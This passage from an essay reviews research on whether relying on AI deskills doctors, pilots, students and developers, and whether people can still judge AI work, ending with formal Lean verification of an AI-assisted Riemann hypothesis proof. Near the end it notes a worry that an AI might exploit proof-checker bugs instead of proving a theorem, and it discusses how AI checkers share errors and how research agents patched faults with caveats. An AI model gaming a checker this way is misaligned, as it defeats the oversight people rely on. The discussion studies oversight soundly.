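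The idea that an autonomous life requires social support, such as education, economic independence and civil rights, goes back to Mary Wollstonecraft (Stoljar 2017). A person depends on this support, and it leaves her more able to decide for herself. An AI that taught the developer to find faults in programs would provide the same kind of support. The relational view therefore gives no reason to reject help from AI, but it does give a reason to ask what that help leaves people able to do.

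### Must everyone keep the skill?

A society doesn't need every citizen to be able to program, any more than it needs everyone to fly aeroplanes. Perhaps a few experts could keep the skills needed to oversee AI, and everyone else could give those skills up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a diagnostic AI develops a fault that affects 500 patients, each with a different clinician, and that only 2% of clinicians could recognise it. If those 500 clinicians are a random sample, the probability that none of them recognises the fault is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. On average, 10 would recognise it. So a few skilled people could be almost certain to discover a widespread fault, provided someone collects their reports and can act on them. But the other 490 patients would get a wrong diagnosis first, and a fault that affected only one patient would go unrecognised 98% of the time.

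The division of labour is therefore a good answer to the fear that a society must lose control whenever most of its members lose a skill. One weakness is that experts retire, and their successors have to learn somewhere. If beginners hand over to AI the work that used to train them, the 2% could shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

The other weakness is that everyone else comes to depend on the experts. Pettit argues that citizens need to share control over their government in a way that lets no group gain power over the rest. If everyone who understood a country's AI systems worked for the company that sold them, the country would have little control despite having plenty of skill. The experts would need to be independent of the company, and other people would need ways to challenge and remove them.

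### Individual and collective self-government

An individual can generally govern herself without the skills of any particular trade. But she has to know what she wants well enough to tell whether an AI is helping her get it. She must also be able to refuse its help and turn elsewhere, perhaps to another person who has the skill. She needs the skill herself when nobody else could step in quickly enough, as a pilot does if the autopilot fails during a landing.

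Experts can't take over all of this for her. An engineer can tell her whether an AI's calculations are right, but not whether she wants to spend her life in the career it recommends. A friend might help her think about that, but if she has left such questions to the AI for years, she may have little practice in answering them, and no specialist can maintain that skill for her.

A people governs itself only if enough of its members can judge the AI systems it relies on without getting their judgments from those systems. It also needs institutions that listen to these members and have the power to stop or replace a system, and citizens who can hold those institutions to account. Most citizens don't need technical skill for this, but they must be able to follow a public argument about whether things are going well.

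A country could have excellent inspectors and strong laws while most of its citizens let an AI choose their jobs, friends and opinions. Its people would collectively control the AI, at least while they still formed their own opinions about how to vote. Another country might be full of capable, self-reliant people who could do nothing about the foreign company whose AI ran their hospitals and power grid.

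## Does human skill fall when AI does the work?

According to the counterargument, people who hand a skill to AI can lose the ability to check its work. How often this happens depends partly on how much unaided skill they lose, and a low score once the AI is gone isn't enough to measure that loss. A cyclist who has to walk to work takes longer, but that doesn't mean cycling has weakened her legs. Similarly, the developer may have been slow that weekend only because she lacked a good tool.

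Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, explain what it would take to show that the person has changed. The relevant comparison is between two histories that the same person could have had. Let *X*₀ be her state at the start, Γ a period of working with AI, and Γᶜ an alternative, such as working without it. If Φ gives the state she ends up in, the effect of the AI is

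Φ(*X*₀, Γ) − Φ(*X*₀, Γᶜ).

The clinician in the invented example scores 35 points lower without her AI system than with it, which shows how much she depends on it today. Her unaided average has fallen from 70 to 55, but it might have fallen to 65 anyway because her patients' illnesses became harder to diagnose. In that case, using the AI has lowered her unaided average by only 10 points.

The same person can't both use AI and go without it over the same period, so researchers approximate the comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and then testing everyone without it. They also need to say when they did the test, because both groups keep changing. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held mistaken beliefs about psychology. Some talked to an AI that argued against their mistake, and immediately afterwards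 they believed it 37 points less, on a 100-point scale, than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. Two months later the difference had shrunk to 21 points, partly because the corrected group had relapsed by 6 points, but mostly because the other group had come to believe the mistake about 10 points less without any correction.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

AI might cause people to lose a skill they have, prevent them from learning one, or weaken the general abilities that all skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, treat these possibilities separately. They think handing practice to AI will almost certainly hinder learning and may let existing skills decay, since people need practice both to gain a skill and to keep it. They are more hopeful about the general abilities.

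Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI performs, what remains?* that failing to learn a skill in the first place is called "never-skilling". The difference matters to the relocation reply, because a student who has always let an AI write her programs has no skill to relocate. A defender of the reply could still say that she and the AI have the skill together, but couldn't reassure her that a skill once in her head is now somewhere else.

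Deskilling is also easier to notice than a failure to learn the skill in the first place and, in principle, easier to repair. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it considers, because a doctor's results fall below her own earlier ones. The obvious remedy is to give her back the practice that the AI took over. A doctor who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison, and she needs teaching, which takes longer than a refresher.

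### Experienced doctors and pilots

The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen and then used it on some days but not others.

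Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the AI system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged about 28 years of experience.

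This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But 45% of them were men, up from 38%, and men have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once the doctors had been using AI. They could not fully account for patients' reasons for coming, which were unknown for more than a third of patients.

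Margondai and colleagues collect other published objections. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. It included only 19 doctors, though most of them did worse, so one or two bad performers can't explain the result. The secondary outcomes, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced ones, did not fall significantly, which critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

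The objection about secondary outcomes is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall is nearly the same proportion as the main result, although it could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% fall.

Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less carefully on days without them. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider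 this harmless so long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

This resembles the relocation reply with a sensible condition attached. But the letter is wrong that the Polish results show reallocation already happening, because Budzyń and colleagues measured a decline in the doctors' performance at one task and no improvement at any other.

In a response printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result. They add that if doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and get worse at examining the others, the trial will exaggerate how much the AI helps. Defenders of the relocation reply rely on comparisons between people with AI and people without it, so part of the apparent gain could be the loss of skill that they deny.

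A later trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
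|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse after using it than before. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse after using the AI, five did better and two stayed the same.

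The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish ones. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they mostly ignored it, which would make it unlikely to deskill them. The results are also quite uncertain, because the confidence interval for these doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

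Pedersen and colleagues also tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once people stop using AI. That would be reassuring about the long run, but a doctor whose AI breaks down one morning, like the Polish doctors, has no time to recover lost skill.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and others report a three-year study at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. These doctors may have improved over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide some harm from the AI.

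Aviation has a longer history of automation. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that pilots had largely kept their manual skills but had become worse at following the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. Budzyń and his co-authors cite other research in which automation weakened manual flying too. A pilot who can still land by hand but fails to notice a faulty instrument has kept much of the ability to replace the autopilot but lost some of the ability to evaluate it. This precedent is discouraging because diagnosing problems and deciding what to do are among the tasks people now hand to AI.

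### Learners

Researchers can randomise learners more easily than senior doctors, so experiments on learning come closer to the comparison between two histories. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics without AI, with an unrestricted assistant based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI. Riva and colleagues report that students with the unrestricted assistant scored 48% higher than those without AI during practice, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

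The lower exam score is less certain than it looks. Bastani's team assigned whole classrooms to each version, and students in the same classroom share a teacher and other influences. The data contain 2,848 observations but only 44 classrooms, so Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues repeated the analysis with methods designed for a small number of groups. The estimated loss from the unrestricted assistant was still 5.4 points out of 100, but the 95% confidence interval now ran from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5.

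The gains during practice remained after the correction. Students with the tutor version scored 36 points higher in practice than students without AI, yet their exam results were almost the same. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much the students with the tutor were learning. The exam took place minutes after the practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered a month later.

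A study from the AI company Anthropic is closer to the developer's own work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged about 50% and those without it about 67%, according to Riva and colleagues. Among those with the assistant, developers who asked conceptual questions or requested explanations tended to learn more. Nobody in the study knew the library beforehand, so the result concerns failure to acquire a skill and gives no direct reason to think that a developer will forget a programming language she has used for years.

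Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, people solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked on 11 more. About half the people had an assistant running on GPT-5 for those 11. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three final problems. People given the assistant solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%.

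An earlier version of the experiment produced a wider gap, 57% to 74%, but it excluded people who solved too few problems along the way. Weak solvers in the AI group could meet this requirement by asking the AI, so more of them stayed in the experiment. In an experiment on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% to 89%, and the people who had lost their AI also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI makes people less persistent. They suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone feels harder than before.

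These experiments show that using AI can change how people perform just afterwards. They don't show deskilling, because a session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to erase an adult's knowledge of fractions. The people without AI may have done better because they had just practised on 11 problems, and some of those who lost access to AI may have stopped caring, since their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or grows with daily use.

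People who mostly asked the assistant for answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. That gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups rather than from any protective effect of asking for hints. Those who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had one. Neither of these groups had any help from AI, so the difference between them probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an assistant.

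The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who requested AI help did worse once it was gone, and their later performance was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

People can also learn an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vicente and others trained 86 medical students on a simulated diagnostic task. Some had advice from an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type. When they later worked alone, these students got 26% of that type wrong, while students who had trained without AI got 1% wrong. They did slightly better than the other students on the remaining cases, so an average over all the cases would partly hide the problem.

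Other research finds that people keep some of what they gain from AI. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant kept part of their higher productivity during outages. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, those who had used AI did better on a later task without it, but the advantage was concentrated among senior lawyers. AI had improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' while they were using it, but on average the junior lawyers showed no gain when they worked without it.

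*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cites an experiment in which AI help improved performance at the time, with no detectable fall in skill afterward. It concludes that the studies by Bastani, by Liu, and by Shen and Tamkin do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

Calculators are an encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But these students were in mathematics lessons, where a teacher decided what they should learn to do, and an adult who uses an AI assistant to finish a job has no teacher to decide this.

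### General mental abilities

Cash and colleagues doubt that AI will make people stupid, a much broader harm than the loss of particular skills, because general abilities are hard to change even when people try. Training on a mental task usually makes people better at that task and not much else, so neglecting a task may do similarly narrow damage. But they note that schooling seems to change general abilities modestly, and that nobody knows what decades of offloading mental work, or offloading it from early childhood, would do.

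The largest body of evidence concerns older adults. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 people, which linked technology use to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Technology may keep people's minds active, but people whose minds are failing also probably give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern. And someone can avoid dementia and still forget how to program, so the review provides little evidence about deskilling. By contrast, another study they cite found that people who habitually used GPS had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years.

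A widely discussed study by Kosmyna and others recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine, or alone. Brain regions were less strongly connected in people who used the language model, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. This is unsurprising, since people can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that the results describe brain activity during the task and do not establish permanent damage.

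Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, looked specifically for evidence of harm. They found 565 empirical papers on digital technology in general and 22 more on AI. All the AI studies collected data on a single occasion, although two also had parts that lasted weeks, and most compared people who already used AI to different degrees. Such comparisons can't show whether AI weakens people's thinking or whether people who think less carefully use more AI.

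### Keeping a skill through practice

If skills fade because people stop practising them, practising without AI should preserve them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, in real work or in simulations, and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Some industries already have similar rules. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that nuclear reactor operators must practise and take periodic tests. It adds that an aviation regulator encouraged pilots to practise but didn't measure whether they did.

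It is unclear how well such rules work for AI. Cash and colleagues list refresher training, and how often people would need it, among the open questions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* says that researchers have yet to measure the effect of requiring people to keep skills in reserve. It proposes a trial that would measure people's expertise before they get AI, introduce the AI to groups in random order, and give randomly chosen people extra training to replace the practice they lose. If unaided skill fell only in people without the training, lost practice would be the likely cause. If it didn't fall in either group, the fear of deskilling would be exaggerated for that task.

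Researchers have had some success changing how people use AI, which would be easier than making them work without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people received feedback meant to help them judge when to rely on an AI assistant. They asked it for answers less often, and in a later test without AI they did about as well as, but no better than, people who had never had it. That is a good result for anyone who wants AI's help without falling behind.

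The developer could try something similar by asking her assistant for explanations, or she could write her own code one day a week. If Krakauer's model is right, she should start before her skill has fallen far. But no experiment has yet shown whether one day a week is enough, or whether one day a month would work just as well.

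## Can people judge AI work they could no longer do themselves?

The developer's fading skill would matter less if she could still tell good programs from bad ones. Most people judge work they couldn't do, as when diners decide whether they like a soup or tenants notice that the roof leaks. If judging work generally takes so little of the skill needed to do it, people could hand many skills to AI and keep the ability to evaluate its work, which is part of what self-government requires.

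### Judging and doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone who sees the answer 89 × 97 can check it in a minute. Similarly, a developer who has forgotten how to write a sorting routine can still see whether a list the AI sorted is in order, without knowing how the AI did it.

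The diner is also a good judge because the soup is supposed to please her. Margondai and colleagues separate this kind of judgment, knowing what one wants, from the skill of checking work. They think handing tasks to AI does not obviously weaken the first, but that checking is just the sort of skill that fades without practice.

People can judge the result they see and still miss the part that matters most. A soup can taste delicious and make the diner ill by morning, and preventing that takes someone who knows what goes wrong in kitchens. Similarly, a developer can run an AI-written program and see that it does what she asked, but a security hole has no visible effect until someone attacks.

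Bad work can also look like good work. Early in 2026, mathematicians set AI models ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. Models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. A reader who couldn't follow the arguments could not easily have picked out the two good proofs. Newer models are far better at mathematics.

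Even choosing what to check takes skill. Suppose a 2,000-line program has one faulty line, and a developer has time to examine 100 lines closely. If she picks them at random, she has a 5% chance of including the fault. If she suspects from experience that the fault is in the 400 lines that handle dates and payments, and she is right, picking only from those lines raises her chance to 25%.

She might keep this sense of where to look after she has forgotten the syntax, much as a retired gymnast can coach a somersault she can no longer do. The reverse can also happen, as with the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but had become worse at diagnosing failures. How well people work unaided is therefore a rough guide to how well they can judge, and testing their judgment directly would be better.

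### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have run many such tests, most of them on older systems. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others combined 370 results from 106 experiments. As Margondai and colleagues report, people working with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

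Working with the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI alone outperformed people, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

These averages apply more to earlier AI than to current systems, because most of the experiments predate today's language models and used fairly simple systems that sorted cases into categories. The results also varied widely. By the usual measure, nearly 98% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular person and AI.

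A person who checks a good AI's answers can make the final results less accurate. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of them right. The pair gains a point when the person overrules a wrong answer and loses one when she overrules a right answer. Right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so she improves the score only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI gets 99% right, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. A person whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from raising the score to lowering it as the AI improves.

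A defender of the relocation reply could conclude that the human reviewer should stop overruling the AI. That seems correct if all that matters is how many answers are right and the AI really is right 99% of the time. But somebody has to measure the AI's accuracy and notice if it falls. The reviewer can also do useful work without overruling the AI, by sending doubtful answers for a second look.

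Later experiments with language models and medical AI show people relying on AI both too much and too little. In a 2024 study by Goh and others, access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Dratsch and others gave radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the ratings were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect, but even at 45% accuracy, radiologists got most of these cases wrong.

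This is some evidence that skill helps people judge AI, and stronger evidence that skill isn't enough. The radiologists could read a mammogram without help, but many evidently gave the AI's suggestion more weight than what they could see. Better AI may make this overreliance worse. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters given a higher-quality AI were less careful when reading applications, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. In a later study, business consultants who used AI on a task just beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than consultants who worked without it.

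Skilled people can also misjudge how much their tools help them overall. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so we can learn little from the trial about how useful current ones are. But it does suggest that the developer's own impression is weak evidence of how well her assistant works.

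None of these experiments isolates the effect of losing a skill. To do that, researchers could show the same AI mistakes to people who have kept the skill, people who have let it lapse and people who never had it. They should use a current model, because its mistakes will be rarer and probably harder to see.

People also differ in how hard they try to check. Lee and others surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported doing less critical thinking. The workers also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. If these reports are accurate, many of them now spend their effort mainly on judging AI work, and those who trust AI most put in the least effort. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the link between trust and less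 thinking might be harmless, because people may trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, distinguishes carrying out the steps of a task from governing it, which means setting its goals and standards, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. In Ru's account, someone who lets an AI do most of the steps can still govern the work, while someone who does much of it by hand may take the AI's word for what the problem is and what a good answer would look like. The second person seems more skilled and more involved but is in a worse position to evaluate the AI.

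### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

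Nobody could judge the proof by reading its 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields Medal winner James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

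They could do this because the proof is formal. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure it was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which took about 20 work-years. This allowed a program with no understanding of spheres to verify the proof, which referees with all the relevant skill had been unable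 to do.

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

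That slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous because the kernel would accept the proof. The code may also not state the main theorem at all. This was true of about 38 of the 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, judged against the accompanying papers. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that it passed might easily have assumed so.

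For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this part of the work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose what to prove. The statement fits on one line, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

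Other theorems need much longer statements. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of certain exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

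People could judge the Riemann proof with far less mathematics than it took to find it. They still had to understand the zeta function and how Lean represents it, which they had learned largely by doing mathematics in Lean themselves. But a few such people are enough to check a one-line statement, and everyone else can then rely on their work.

The certificate for a Lean proof also may not cover the written proof released with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not match. For example, one estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but five in the Lean proof.

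Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked for the same argument in the language of the proof checker Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors. Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but anyone who took this as approval of the original argument would have been misled.

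The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks OpenAI's Lean code solves the Navier-Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse parts of it still have to judge those parts for themselves.

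### Two rejected papers

For most work, success can't be defined in one line. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research of this kind, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as though reviewing for a leading conference.

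The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a fix to the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work.

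A mechanical check would have caught very little of this. The code ran, a single script reproduced all the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data. But the agents had rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. To see why that is a serious fault, a reader has to know what a convincing experiment on the question would look like, which the authors had spent months learning.

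The study does not show that only experts could have rejected these papers. Both reviewers also complained about unclear writing, which a beginner might have noticed. If newer models write clearly but still reason badly, beginners will have one less sign that a paper is flawed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study covered only two questions, so its results are weak evidence about research in general, although a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

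Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment either. NeurIPS, the conference where the original papers had been submitted, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The reviewers could presumably all do research, but few had worked on the exact questions in the papers they reviewed.

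### AI that checks AI

A defender of the relocation reply can answer that evaluation is just another skill, so it can move into the system with the rest. If the developer can't judge her assistant's code, a second AI can judge it for her. This would avoid the dilemma over whether she should check the assistant's work, because the system would check itself.

How well this works depends on whether the two AIs make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first AI gets 5% of cases wrong and the second misses one error in ten. If the second is equally likely to miss any error, only 0.5% of cases end up wrong and unnoticed. Now suppose that half of the first AI's errors come from a misconception that the second shares, so that it always misses them. The proportion rises to

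5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 2.75%.

A third AI with the same misconception would reduce this only to about 2.5%, and a hundred more would not bring it below 2.5%. Yet the developer might find their unanimous agreement very convincing.

Using a model from another company may help people check AI work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which one AI chooses a research question and carries out the study, and a reviewer from a different model family reruns the study from its records. All five runs produced a finished paper, and outside AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. Rerunning a study can expose a wrong number whatever the reviewer believes. The quality ratings are harder to interpret because they also came from AI, and different companies' models may well learn similar misconceptions from similar text.

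The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers too. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults the human experts later found. But it listed the worst faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

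The AI reviewers could apparently identify problems that the agents could not fix, which is better than one might have feared. But it is hard to know how good the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To test the reviewers properly, Kirgis and colleagues would also have needed some good papers, and someone able to tell that they were good.

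Another approach is to use AI to make judging easier. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which debate raised weaker judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information the judges lacked. In other settings the gains were smaller or absent. Debate might let the developer judge somewhat more than she could alone, but she would still have to recognise the better argument.

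### Where the regress ends

Each new checker also needs checking. If every checker is another AI that people can't judge, they never get a reason to trust any of them. The chain of checks can end in a fact that does not come from an AI, such as whether the patient recovers or the program crashes. Such facts are excellent evidence, but they can arrive too late, and a patient may recover in spite of a bad diagnosis. The chain can also end in a check simple enough, or well enough understood, for people to have good grounds to trust it.

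The Riemann proof shows what the second ending requires. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, using one computer to check another's work isn't circular here because Lean's checker works very differently from an AI model. The checker applies fixed rules literally, whereas a language model is statistical, so a second language model might accept a faulty argument because it is persuasive, but persuasiveness has no effect on the checker.

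The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users ran important proofs through several checkers, assuming that a bug in one would probably not be in another. In 2026, AI became very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless asked to. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe how a false proof could have passed both the official kernel and an outside checker by exploiting a separate bug in each. Both bugs have since been fixed.

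That possibility exposes a weakness in relying on independent checkers. Two programs with unrelated bugs are unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can write a proof that exploits them together. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. Con-leche and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

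Something also has to check the proof about con-leche, and the computers have to work properly. But these doubts are narrow, and mathematicians already rely on set theory for nearly everything else, so it seems reasonable to stop asking for another checker at this point.

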